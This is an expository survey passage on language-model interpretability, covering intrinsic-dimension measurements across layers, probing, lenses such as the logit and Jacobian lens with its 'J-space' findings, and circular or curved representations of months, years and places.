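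With 10,000 texts, Δ is 0.0002 if every nearest neighbour in A is also the nearest in B. If the ranks average 5,000, as they would by chance, Δ is 1. Δ also depends on the direction of the comparison. Suppose layer A encodes both topic and author, while layer B encodes only topic. Neighbours in A share a topic, so they are also close in B, but neighbours in B may have different authors and lie far apart in A. Δ(A→B) is then low and Δ(B→A) is high.

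The imbalance from each layer to the first layer also peaked, in a range of layers that largely overlapped with the dimension peak. Texts that were neighbours in these middle layers had often been far apart at the input. The peak layers also predicted neighbours in fewer of the layers after them, which suggests that the arrangement changes again after the peak.

Where the peaks of two models overlapped, the imbalance between them was consistently low, so the models placed similar texts near each other. Neighbours in Pythia and OPT, which had the highest dimensions, predicted neighbours in the other models better than the reverse. Some layers outside the peaks also matched, so layers from two models can match without a high dimension.

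### What probes can read at the peak

Cheng and colleagues then trained a small probe, with one hidden layer of 200 units, on each layer's hidden states. In two tasks, the probe predicted surface features of a sentence, namely its length and which of 1,000 words it contained. Accuracy on both fell before or during the peak. Accuracy on the word task usually recovered later, perhaps because the model was by then preparing to output a particular word.

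Three other tasks required some grasp of grammar or meaning. The probe had to detect whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, two clauses were in the wrong order, or a noun or verb had been replaced at random, as in "she drank a cup of gravel". Accuracy on these tasks generally levelled off during the peak in dimension and stayed high in later layers, so the information remained decodable after the dimension fell. Linear classifiers for the sentiment of film reviews and for toxic comments followed the same pattern.

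The researchers checked the probes by shuffling the labels, and accuracy dropped to chance. They treat this as equivalent to Hewitt and Liang's selectivity test, but it is a weaker control. Memorising can let a probe solve Hewitt and Liang's control task, but it doesn't help the probe predict randomly shuffled labels for new sentences.

None of these experiments changed the dimension to see how the output would respond, a test that Cheng and colleagues leave to future work. A high dimension may therefore accompany the processing of meaning without being what makes it possible.

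### Peak or valley?

Valeriani and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion a year earlier. They mainly studied transformers trained on proteins and images. In the protein models, the dimension peaked at about 20 to 32 in the first third of the layers, then dropped to a long plateau between 5 and 7. The researchers counted how many of each protein's ten nearest neighbours were distant evolutionary relatives. The share rose gradually during the peak, reached about 80% on the plateau and fell to about 40% in the last hidden layer. In the larger image models, neighbours were most likely to show the same kind of object at a local minimum of the dimension, about 40% of the way through the layers.

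Their evidence on language was preliminary. In Llama-2-70B, the dimension had three peaks and two local minima. Sentences with the same sentiment were most often neighbours at the first minimum, about 30% of the way through the layers. Cheng and colleagues found a peak in that same range (roughly 20–60% of depth) in most of their models. The two groups agree fairly well on where meaning emerges in language models, but not on whether the dimension is high or low there.

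Cheng and colleagues suggest that differences in method explain part of the conflict. Valeriani and colleagues averaged the hidden states of all tokens in a sequence instead of using only the last token's. But when they tested averaging on an image classifier, it lowered the dimension without changing the overall shape of the curve.

How each group detected meaning may matter more. Suppose the first coordinate of a hidden state encodes sentiment and the second encodes topic. Two positive reviews lie at (1,0) and (1,3), and a negative one at (−1,0). The nearest neighbour of the first positive review is the negative one, at a distance of 2, so a test based on neighbours fails. A linear probe can still separate positive from negative by using the first coordinate. If a later layer shrinks the topic coordinate to a third, the second positive review moves to (1,1) and becomes the nearest neighbour.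 Both groups could therefore be right. Meaning might become linearly decodable while the dimension is high, and dominate distances only after other variation has shrunk.

*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a result closer to the valley account. Qwen models and Gemma3-12B had to follow the same abstract rules with different vocabularies. The dimension dropped in the intermediate layers, although Gemma's curve was broader and more variable. Texts that share a few rules vary much less than random Wikipedia passages, so the choice of task may also determine whether researchers find a peak or a valley.

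### Middle layers on practical tasks

Many applications use hidden states from the last layer to represent a text, for instance to sort documents or find similar ones. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested every layer on 32 such tasks, including classification, clustering and ranking. They used Pythia, Llama 3, the older model BERT, and Mamba, which is not a transformer. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one, with average gains of 2% to 16%. With so many layers to choose from, one would sometimes score higher by luck, but luck wouldn't explain why the best layer was often near the middle in all the architectures. The last layer probably does worse because it specialises in predicting the next token and loses information that is useful for other tasks.

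Skean and colleagues also report a "compression valley" in the middle layers of Pythia, which seems to contradict the dimension peak. They measured entropy, S = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of the hidden states' total squared length along the i-th of a set of perpendicular directions. Two directions with equal shares give 1 bit, while shares of 99% and 1% give 0.08 bits. The main difference is that they measured how the tokens within one text spread out, while Cheng and colleagues compared the last tokens of thousands of texts. The tokens of each text could lie close to a single line even if the lines for different texts pointed in many directions.

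The valley is also partly due to the first token's unusually large hidden state, described in the previous section, so a low value doesn't necessarily mean that the model has compressed the meaning of the text.

### Dimension at individual tokens and texts

A single estimate per layer does not show how widely the dimension varies between tokens. *Less is More* (Ruppik, von Rohrscheidt and colleagues, 2025) measured this variation by applying TwoNN separately to the 128 nearest neighbours of each token, mostly in the last layer of small models. When the researchers trained the model RoBERTa further on a set of dialogues, the average dimension fell clearly for new dialogues from the same set, but hardly changed for Wikipedia articles or Reddit comments.

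They also trained a two-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 197, where the count starts again at 0 after 196. The model soon memorised the sums in its training data, and in some runs it later learned to solve new ones, a delayed improvement known as grokking. The dimension started to fall at about the time accuracy on new sums began to rise. When trained on only 10% or 15% of all possible sums, the model never generalised, and the dimension rose and then stayed mostly flat. In a third experiment, on recognising emotions in dialogue, the average dimension dropped from 9.9 to about 7.3 after one pass through the data, then rose to about 8 as the model began to overfit.

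In these experiments, performance improved as the dimension fell, whereas Cheng and colleagues found that the dimension of Pythia's hidden states grew during its general training. The two findings concern different layers, tasks and sets of points. A high or low dimension is not in itself a sign of quality.

Domenichelli and colleagues asked which kinds of text produce hidden states with a high local dimension. For each excerpt of up to 100 tokens, they estimated the dimension around the last token's hidden state from its 1,000 nearest neighbours among 15,000 other excerpts. They then predicted this dimension from 46 features of the text, such as sentence length and the share of pronouns. The features accounted for 44–55% of the variation in the middle layers, compared with about 25% in an early layer and 26–43% in a late one.

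In the early layer, the number of tokens was the best predictor of an excerpt's dimension. In the middle layers, the dimension tended to be lower for excerpts with many common nouns and long words, which are typical of technical writing, and higher for those with more pronouns and explicit subjects, which are common in stories. Domenichelli and colleagues warn that topic and genre could explain part of this, and that a higher dimension doesn't mean a text is more complex.

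Baroni and colleagues controlled the wording more tightly by comparing sentences that joined the same clauses with either "and" or "that", as in "The blacksmith is babbling that the politicians are doubting". In most of the six models, the hidden states for the nested "that" sentences had a higher dimension from around the middle-layer peak onwards. The difference between ambiguous and unambiguous sentences was much smaller.

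### Do token embeddings form a smooth surface?

The manifold hypothesis says that data with many coordinates lie on or near a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions. In *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested this on the vectors in the embedding table, before any layer has processed them. They counted how many tokens lie within a given radius of each token. On a two-dimensional surface, doubling the radius roughly quadruples the count. In d dimensions, it multiplies the count by roughly 2ᵈ, so a log-log plot of count against radius has a slope of about d. If the slope changed more than chance would explain, they rejected the hypothesis of a smooth, gently curving surface at that token.

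| Model | Tokens in vocabulary | Tokens where the test failed | Median dimension, small radius | Median dimension, larger radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 389 | 14 |
| Llemma-7B | 32,016 | 33 | 4,096 | 11 |
| Mistral-7B | 32,016 | 40 | 48 | 6 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 108 | 5 |

Only about one token in a thousand failed the test, but a smooth surface can't have any irregular points. Passing the test doesn't show that the area around a token is smooth. The estimated dimension also varied between tokens, with the middle half of the estimates in Mistral ranging from 9 to 220 at the small radius. Many of the irregular tokens were word fragments or tokens that can only begin a word. Llemma and Mistral have the same vocabulary but different irregular tokens, so the irregularities depend on training as well as on language.

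The test only rules out smooth surfaces with limited curvature, because a smooth surface that bends sharply enough can pass through any finite set of points. Robinson and colleagues predict that prompts containing irregular tokens will produce less stable answers, but they did not test this on the models' outputs.

Researchers disagree about whether later layers smooth out the irregularities. Mabrok (2026) argues in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* that hidden states lie on a smooth manifold from the first layer onwards. In six models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, their intrinsic dimension was 1–3% of the number of coordinates, and estimates of curvature were consistent with a smooth surface. Robinson and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, irregularities in the embeddings carry through to the output of almost any transformer. Low average dimensions don't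 rule out such irregularities, because a few dozen irregular points would barely affect an average over thousands.

### What a dimension count leaves out

Intrinsic dimension doesn't identify which property the hidden states vary with. A set that varies only with temperature and another that varies only with the date could both have an intrinsic dimension of 1. The measure can also miss a property altogether. If true and false statements form two separate clouds, each with ten dimensions, a nearest-neighbour estimate is about 10, the same as for a single cloud, although a probe could easily distinguish them.

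The choice of texts can even reverse a comparison of dimension. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) compared hidden states at nouns and prepositions in Qwen3-8B. With 10,000 samples of each, nouns had a much higher dimension in nearly every layer, but the sample contained over 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions. With 25 different words of each kind and 400 samples per word, prepositions had the higher dimension. The first result may therefore reflect the greater variety of nouns in the sample rather than richer meanings.

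They explain the reversal by asking which points count as neighbours. Hidden states for the same word usually lie close together. If a sample has N points and n different words, each word appears N/n times. Osman and colleagues used GRIDE with k for the further of its two neighbours. If k is smaller than N/n, both neighbours can be the same word in other sentences, and the estimate measures how much context changes that word. If k is larger, at least the further neighbour must be a different word, and the estimate begins to measure how the vocabulary is arranged. The switch therefore begins at:

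n = N/k

With 10,000 samples and a k of 128, the predicted switch begins at about 78 different words. In the first comparison, each preposition appeared about 230 times on average and each noun fewer than four times. The estimates for prepositions and nouns therefore measured different things. The predicted switch matched the data at all six values of k the researchers tested.

This problem doesn't undermine the shuffled-text control, because shuffling leaves word frequencies unchanged, but it complicates the claim that the middle layers discard surface information. In the early and middle layers of Qwen3-8B, nearly all of a noun's closest neighbours were the same noun in other sentences, if the sample contained enough of them. Cheng and colleagues' probes tested for words anywhere in a sentence, so the probes' falling accuracy doesn't show that the model had lost the identity of the last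 word.

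## Reading each layer in the model's own vocabulary

Methods called lenses turn a hidden state into a ranked list of tokens, which helps to identify what the state encodes, something intrinsic dimension can't do. A lens scores the tokens with the model's own unembedding, so unlike a probe, it needs no labelled examples.

### The logit lens

The blogger nostalgebraist described the first of these methods, the logit lens, in 2020. (A logit is a token's score before the softmax.) It applies the model's final rescaling step and its unembedding, W_U, to a hidden state h from an earlier layer:

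logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

The calculation works at any layer because every layer adds to the same residual stream, so the hidden states all have the same number of coordinates. The result is the prediction the model would make if it skipped the remaining layers.

The informal blog post *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* points out that the logit lens assumes an early hidden state is already in the form the last layer uses. Suppose that the last layer represents "Paris" as (1,0) and "Rome" as (0,1), but an early layer represents "Paris" as (0,1) and "Rome" as (1,0), and the layers in between swap the two coordinates. When the model is about to output "Paris", the logit lens at the early layer gives "Rome".

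Something similar seems to happen in real models. To answer one question with "red", Claude Sonnet 4.5 first had to identify Mars. In the later layers, the logit lens gave "Mars" and "red", but in roughly the first 58% of the layers its top tokens were fragments such as "vah" and "valea".

A later variant, the tuned lens, uses a linear map trained for each layer to match the model's final prediction. It predicts the output better than the logit lens, but it tends to skip the model's intermediate steps. On the Mars question, its top token 38% of the way through the layers was already "red".

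### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens replaces all the layers above a hidden state with a single matrix.

To find the matrix, they start with a hidden state at layer ℓ and position t, and calculate how a tiny change to it would shift the final hidden states at that position and all later ones. For tiny changes, the shift is a matrix times the change. This matrix is the Jacobian, and the number in row i and column j is the rate at which final coordinate i changes with coordinate j of the earlier hidden state. They then average the Jacobians over all such pairs of positions in 1,000 passages of 128 tokens, drawn from text similar to pretraining data:

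J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t (for t′ ≥ t)

To read a hidden state, they multiply it by this matrix before applying the unembedding:

J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

If J_ℓ leaves every vector unchanged, this is the logit lens. In the example of Paris and Rome, J_ℓ swaps the coordinates, so the lens correctly gives "Paris". (For Sonnet 4.5, "final" actually means the second-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes made the results noisier.)

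Averaging separates what a direction generally makes the model say from what it does in one text. Suppose a small change along some direction raises the score of "spider" by 2 in each of ten passages. In only one of them, a question about legs, it also raises the score of "eight" by 6. The averages are 2 for "spider" and 0.6 for "eight", so the lens labels the direction "spider".

It also matters that the J-lens counts effects on later tokens. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), which Anthropic invited, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda gives the example of a model that reads "Michael Jordan" and retrieves "basketball", although the next word is probably something else. Nanda notes that versions of the J-lens restricted to a single position scored only slightly better than the logit lens, so most of the measured improvement comes from including later positions.

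Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts. Each prompt required an intermediate concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens ranked these concepts higher than the other lenses did on all six sets, although its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. On multi-step questions, deleting a concept's J-lens direction changed the model's predictions about twice as much as deleting the direction either of the other lenses gave for it.

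In one example, Claude Opus 4.5 had to compute (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing down any steps. The number 21 reached the top of the lens's list about 71% of the way through the layers, 42 at about 79%, and the answer, 49, only in the final layers. The researchers then replaced each number using differences between average hidden states, a method that doesn't involve the lens. Replacing 21 changed the answer only at around 71% of depth, and replacing 42 only at around 79%. Each number therefore appeared in the lens at about the depth where the model was using it.

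### The J-space

Each row of the matrix W_U J_ℓ is a direction that belongs to one token. There are more tokens than dimensions, so the token directions can together span the whole latent space. Any hidden state could then be written as a sum of them if we allowed enough terms. Gurnee and colleagues therefore limit the number of terms:

h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_k v_k + r

The v's are token directions, the a's can't be negative, k is usually at most 25, and r is the remainder. The J-space is the set of points that such a sum can reach with no remainder. In three dimensions, k = 1 would give rays from the origin, and k = 2 would add the flat wedges between pairs of rays. Most points would lie outside both, even if the rays pointed in all directions.

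Researchers have to train a sparse autoencoder and then work out what each of its directions stands for. The directions in the J-space come from the model's own weights, and each has a token as its label.

### Three bands of layers

Layer labels such as L38 and L92 in the Sonnet 4.5 results are percentages of depth, not layer numbers, because the researchers recorded 25 evenly spaced layers and renumbered them from 0 to 100. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) gives the original numbers for two ranges, 9–13 and 18–22, which the study itself labels L38–54 and L75–92. The two sets of labels agree if the 25 layers are numbered from 0 to 24, since 9/24 is 37.5% and 22/24 is 91.7%. Neighbouring labels are about 4 percentage points apart, so no boundary can be more precise than that.

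Gurnee and colleagues first checked whether token directions keep the same arrangement across layers, for instance whether two tokens with similar directions in one layer also have similar directions in another. The layers fell into three blocks: roughly the first third, a long middle block and a short one at the end. The boundaries were less sharp in some models, and recording only some of the layers makes them look sharper than they are.

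They then measured four properties of the lens at each depth:

- **Next-token accuracy** is how often the lens's top tokens include the model's actual prediction.
- **Excess kurtosis** measures whether a few tokens score far above the rest. It is 0 for scores that follow a bell curve, and about 95 if one token in a hundred scores 1 and the others score 0.
- **Autocorrelation** measures how often the same token stays on top at nearby positions, compared with shuffled positions.
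- **Effective dimensionality** is the share of the available dimensions needed to capture most of the variation among the token directions.

| Measure | First third | About 38% to 92% | Last few layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token accuracy | Near zero for the most part | Rises slowly | Jumps |
| Excess kurtosis | Near zero | High | Falls |
| Autocorrelation | Near chance | High | Falls towards chance |
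| Effective dimensionality | Low | High | Rises a little further |

In the middle band, the lens gives a few clear words that persist over several tokens and are mostly not the next word, while in the last layers it gives the next word. For example, Sonnet 4.5 copied a sentence about a painting under the instruction to concentrate on citrus fruits. Partway through "crookedly", the top token was "orange" in several middle layers and "edly", the rest of the word, in the final layers.

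The effective dimensionality describes the token directions rather than the hidden states, so it is separate from the dimension peak that other researchers found in the middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues chose the upper boundary partly by judgement after looking at the curves, and they acknowledge that the next token sometimes appears in the middle band too.

A more serious limitation is that all these measures depend on the lens. A lens that fails in early layers would produce the same low values there.

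### When a mixture becomes a choice

To look for the lower boundary without the lens, the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 inputs that were partly one country and partly another. They used 16 pairs of country names and 40 sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", followed by the country. In place of the country's embedding, they inserted a mixture:

e = (1 − α) e_B + α e_A

An α of 0 gives country B, an α of 1 gives country A, and an α of 0.5 gives an even mixture. At each layer, they measured how far the hidden state had moved along the straight line from its position for pure B to its position for pure A. This share can be written as:

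s = (h − h_B) · (h_A − h_B) / ‖h_A − h_B‖²

For example, if h_B is (0,0), h_A is (4,0) and h is (1,2), the share is 4/16, or 0.25.

In the early layers, the share rose smoothly with α, so a mixture of countries remained a mixture. From about 38% of the model's depth, the hidden state stayed close to one country until α reached a threshold, then switched abruptly to the other. At the most ambiguous α, the shares in early layers clustered around 0.5. By the middle of the band, most were near 0 or 1, so the hidden state was close to one country in some sentences and to the other in the rest.

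This supports a real change at around the depth where the lens starts to work, but the change isn't confined to that point. The researchers also measured how much α has to increase for the share to go from 0.1 to 0.9. This width fell steeply between about 21% and 42% of depth. Much of the sharpening therefore came before the middle band, and it happened somewhat earlier in the J-space than in the rest of the hidden state.

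A sharp switch also doesn't require a special decision mechanism. Suppose each layer changes a share of s to 3s² − 2s³, which leaves 0, 0.5 and 1 unchanged and moves other values towards the nearer of 0 and 1. A share of 0.40 becomes 0.35, then 0.28, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.03, so five mild steps nearly remove one side of the mixture. The experiment also used only country names, and models never receive mixed embeddings in normal use.

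### About 25 directions but only a few ideas

Gurnee and colleagues estimated how many token directions a hidden state contains at once by adding directions one at a time to approximate it, stopping when another one helped less than a random direction would. The count was close to zero in the first third of the layers and levelled off at a median of about 25 in the middle band. Together, these directions never accounted for more than 10% of the variance of the hidden states, after subtracting what random directions would explain.

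Twenty-five directions may represent fewer than 25 ideas. When Sonnet 4.5 had read only the word "shark" in a list, the lens already gave "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". The researchers therefore tested the model on lists of 80 words. At each comma, they counted a word from the list as present if it ranked among the lens's top 25 tokens in any layer of the middle band.

When the words in a list were unrelated, only about six of those read so far appeared in the readout at any comma, however long the list grew. Any single layer showed only one or two. With words from a single category, nearly all 80 appeared within the first few items, including words the model hadn't read yet, which memory for individual words can't explain. The model had apparently recognised the category, and the lens showed this as many separate animal names. When a list changed from animals to colours, colours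 dominated the readout after a single colour word.

These numbers depend on the threshold. With a top-25 cutoff, each layer can contribute at most 25 words, and the larger counts are possible only because they combine 14 of the recorded layers. The researchers found the same contrast between related and unrelated words at other thresholds, but the figure of six is not a fixed capacity.

Whether two topics appear at the same token also depends on the task. When Sonnet 4.5 had to think of two kinds of things while copying a sentence, words for both often appeared at the same token, at about the rate expected by chance. When it had to think of one kind of thing and solve an arithmetic problem, one appeared at only 9% of the tokens where the other was present, compared with 29% expected by chance.

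### What lies outside the J-space

More than 90% of the variance of the hidden states therefore lies outside the J-space. Much of it seems to concern syntax and bookkeeping. The researchers found that, at any depth, at most about 15% of a sparse autoencoder's directions were closely aligned with a few token directions without simply promoting the next word. The unaligned directions included one for the variable in a countdown loop and one for the first digit of a page range in a citation.

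Information outside the J-space can still affect the output. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 continued passages whose lines all had about the same width. It broke the line in about the right place, so it was using the width, but no numbers appeared in the lens. Swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties didn't move the line break. When asked for the width of the same lines, the model answered 46. This time, numbers appeared in the lens at twenty positions, and the same swap changed the answer to 65.

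A small share of the variance can also have a large effect on the model's answers. The researchers used 90 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such as a country. They split the average hidden state for each possible intermediate into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part held only about 10–15% of the variance, but replacing it with another concept's inside part produced the matching new answer in 61% of trials. Replacing the outside part did so in 28%. That figure fell to 6% when the researchers held the relevant token directions at their original values, so most of the outside part's effect passed through the J-space in later layers.

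A similar test on naming a concept is less informative because the method selects directions by their effect on the model's output. These directions also encode the steps of a calculation, which is more surprising.

The researchers then removed the ten strongest token directions at every position, except those for words the model was about to output. When they did this over a wide range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero. The model still wrote fluently and did almost as well as before on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage. Its performance on mathematics problems fell much less when it could write out its steps.

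A word that appears in the lens is evidence that the model could output it, and sometimes that the model is using it. We can conclude much less when a word doesn't appear, because the model may encode and use the same information in another form.

### Concepts without a token and silent early layers

The vocabulary limits what the lens can find. "Photosynthesis" is several tokens long, so the lens can show at most the fragment "phot". Some concepts may have no short name. This may partly explain why, in the earlier swapping experiments, replacing one country with another gave the right new answer in 42 of 48 trials, but replacing one number with another never did. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may encode them along directions that don't match their tokens.

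To extend the method to longer words, Gurnee and colleagues built a "template lens" for about 12,700 common words. For each word, they had Claude write passages that led up to it without using it, then averaged the model's hidden states at the end of those passages and adjusted for how hidden states vary in general. On 126 questions whose intermediate concept was one to four tokens long, the J-lens did much worse as the concepts got longer, while the template lens did about equally well at every length. When the Tchaikovsky and Beethoven templates were swapped, the model's answer for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* changed from Russian to German. But the template lens sometimes shows the answer too early, as the tuned lens does, and someone has to choose its vocabulary in advance.

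The early layers are harder to interpret. They may contain nothing the model could express in words, or they may contain such content in a form the lens can't decode. An average Jacobian is a linear approximation of all the later layers, so it has the most to approximate when it starts near the input. In the first third of the layers, the token directions also lie in a small subspace, which makes them hard to tell apart.

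The experiment with mixed countries suggests that something changes at around 38% of depth, but it doesn't show that the earlier layers have no readable content. When the input was a single country, its name began to appear in the lens after only a few layers. Probes in other models have also read sentence length and individual words from early hidden states. The early band is best understood as the layers where this lens rarely gives a usable reading.

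### How much of this is new?

The J-lens takes its use of the unembedding from the logit lens and its layer-by-layer correction from the tuned lens. Researchers had already averaged Jacobians over a handful of examples to model single relations, such as the one between a musician and an instrument.

Others had used Jacobians to describe whole models. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, changed how the gradient is calculated, without changing the model's weights or predictions, so that a Jacobian reproduces the output almost exactly. This worked on models from several families, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, but each Jacobian is valid for only one input. The J-lens is less accurate, but its averaging produces one matrix per layer that applies to any text, so its directions can be compared between texts.

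Nanda accepts that the J-lens is better than the logit lens but considers this much less interesting than the evidence that models store intermediate results in a shared form. That evidence doesn't depend on the J-lens being the best possible tool, since researchers can find many of the same concepts in later layers with the logit lens.

### The comparison with a global workspace

Gurnee and colleagues call the middle band a "workspace", after global workspace theory, a neuroscientific theory of consciousness. According to the theory, many specialised systems in the brain work separately and unconsciously, and information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared workspace that makes it available to all of them.

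Part of the evidence for this comparison comes from the model's weights. In the middle band, MLP layers amplified token directions up to about ten times as strongly as random directions, and a small set of attention heads was especially good at copying them from one position to another. Switching off the top 1% of these heads left only 67% of the lens's top 25 tokens in the most affected layers, compared with 86% for other heads, and changed the model's top prediction at just 5% of positions.

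The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, welcome the parallel but point out that a transformer has none of the feedback loops that sustain activity in the brain. They note that 25 concepts would be far more than the three or four items human working memory is usually estimated to hold, though they suspect that many of the 25 are aspects of the same idea.

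In the same collection, Butlin, Shiller and colleagues find strong evidence for a privileged set of representations, but not yet for a single system that connects them. Different token directions could influence the model through separate mechanisms, and might all seem unusually influential only because the lens selects directions with large effects on later output. Knowing how information enters the J-space would help settle this, but nobody has explained it yet.

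The layer measurements don't depend on the comparison with the brain. The informal blog post *J-Space* stresses that the measurements also don't show whether a model has experiences.

### Replications on open models

Most of the published measurements come from Anthropic's models, whose weights outsiders can't examine. Nanda and two collaborators replicated the core claims on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, using a J-lens averaged over only 25 passages. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concept worked at earlier layers than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model computes the answer from the intermediate concept. But in some of the Qwen prompts Nanda looked at, the two swaps were about equally effective.

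The Qwen experiments also illustrate how much the reading of a layer depends on the model's vocabulary. Some Chinese tokens stand for whole phrases, and several that mean roughly "what does this mean?" appeared when the model read ambiguous sentences. Suppressing these tokens seemed to make the model worse at working out the context, although Nanda describes this result as preliminary. An English-based vocabulary might have no single token for the same concept.

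Other evidence is informal. Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens*, a public viewer, covers models from the Gemma, Llama, GPT-OSS and Qwen families. When a Qwen model is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the viewer lists "spiders" first. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* offers ready-made lenses for Qwen and Gemma models with 27 to 122 billion parameters, but publishing a lens doesn't test whether its readings are right. The blog post on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, reports a failed replication. Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know whether small models have a J-space as rich as that of large ones.

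The layer boundaries and capacity estimates are less certain than the basic finding that models represent intermediate concepts that don't appear in their output. Nanda considers the evidence for the boundaries and estimates largely plausible, but warns that some of it may have other explanations or may not apply to other models.

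## Months in a circle, years on a curve, cities on a map

A lens reads one hidden state at a time, but researchers can also compare the hidden states of related words. The months lie roughly on a circle in calendar order, years lie along a curve, and a simple probe can place cities on a map using the hidden states of their names. Similar shapes appear in static word embeddings, and counts of which words occur near each other explain many of them, so we can't conclude from the shapes alone that the model contains a calendar or an atlas.

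### Reading places and dates from names

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for such a map in three Llama-2 models and six Pythia models. They ran each name through the model, took the hidden state at its last token, and trained a linear probe at every layer to predict latitude and longitude, or a date. They scored the probes by R² on new names. An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means predictions no better than always guessing the average. At 60% of depth, the scores were:

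| Names | Number | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.885 |
| News headlines (publication date) | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.746 |

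The scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Asking for the location in the prompt made little difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores. More flexible probes scored barely higher than the linear ones, so most of the information these probes could find was available in linear form.

Gurnee and Tegmark saw that the map could come from the probe's labels. Even if a model had only one direction per country, the probe could place every city at the centre of its country. So they trained probes with one country left out at a time. They measured error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to a place's true location than its own predicted position was. Chance would give 0.5. For Llama-2-70B, leaving out the country raised the error from 0.071 to 0.164. The probes tended to put the missing country in the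 right direction relative to the others, but not in the right position.

They called this weak evidence for a real map, because a model might also have directions for larger regions that span several countries. They also found single neurons that tracked location or date. Fixing the value of one such neuron in layer 19 of Llama-2-7B changed the decade the model predicted for a song, a film and a book. They concluded that language models have "basic ingredients of a world model", though not a full model of how the world works.

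### Circles of days and months

A single direction cannot represent a circle. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to search for circles and similar shapes. They expected an autoencoder to cover a circle with many similar directions, so they grouped its directions by cosine similarity and rebuilt the hidden states from one group at a time. In layer 7 of GPT-2 small, they found groups for the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century, each arranged in order around a circle. They also found circles for the days and months in Mistral 7B.

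A two-dimensional shape might just be two unrelated properties plotted together, such as latitude and longitude, where knowing one does little to help predict the other. On a circle, knowing the first coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the second. Engels and colleagues based statistical tests on this difference, and the three calendar groups ranked 9th, 15th and 28th out of 1,000.

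A model can represent the months in a circle and still be unable to do calendar arithmetic. On questions like "Four months from January is", GPT-2 got 10 of 144 right, while Mistral 7B got 125 and Llama 3 8B got 143. In the two larger models, changing the position on the circle changed the answer, so these models use the part of the hidden state that contains the circle.

Language models may not count around the circle, however. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B calculates the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. The features it uses for the sum repeat every 2, 5 or 10 steps rather than every 12, which suits decimal addition. The two findings are compatible if the model reads the month from the circle and uses a general addition mechanism for the arithmetic.

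### Do distances along the curve mean anything?

The right order is a weaker property than the right distances. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, worked out when a curve in latent space preserves the distances between the values of a concept, such as the number of days between two dates. They scale the vectors v and v′ for two values to length 1, which gives:

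‖v − v′‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ

Let d be the distance between the two values, and assume that for nearby values the cosine depends only on d², through a smooth function g that starts at 1 and falls. Then for small d:

‖v − v′‖² ≈ −2g′(0) d²

Each small step along the curve therefore has length d times the same constant, √(−2g′(0)), so the length of the path between two points is proportional to the distance between their values. This holds only along the curve, because a straight line between two distant points cuts across it.

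To measure distance along a curve, Modell and colleagues linked each point to its nearest neighbours and added up the links. They did this for the years from 1900 to 1999 in layer 7 of GPT-2 small. The order was almost perfect, with a rank correlation of 0.97, but recent years lay further apart than early ones. When they measured time as log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year GPT-2 was released, the correlation between distances along the curve and distances in time was 0.99. On this scale, the decade from 1989 to 1999 is about 4.6 times as long as the one from 1900 to 1910. They tried the logarithm after the plain scale had failed, so the good fit needs confirmation in other models.

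In one of OpenAI's text embedding models, the representations of dates of the year fitted a circle of 365 days well, with a correlation of 0.97. Modell and colleagues also plotted Mistral's representations of days and months in three dimensions instead of two, and the loops bent up and down through the third.

### Seven points or a continuous ring?

Engels and colleagues found some evidence that the positions between weekdays on the circle are meaningful, which a smooth curve through the seven days doesn't show by itself. In layer 30 of Mistral 7B, "very early on Monday" lay closer to Sunday than "very late on Monday" did, as if the circle represented continuous time.

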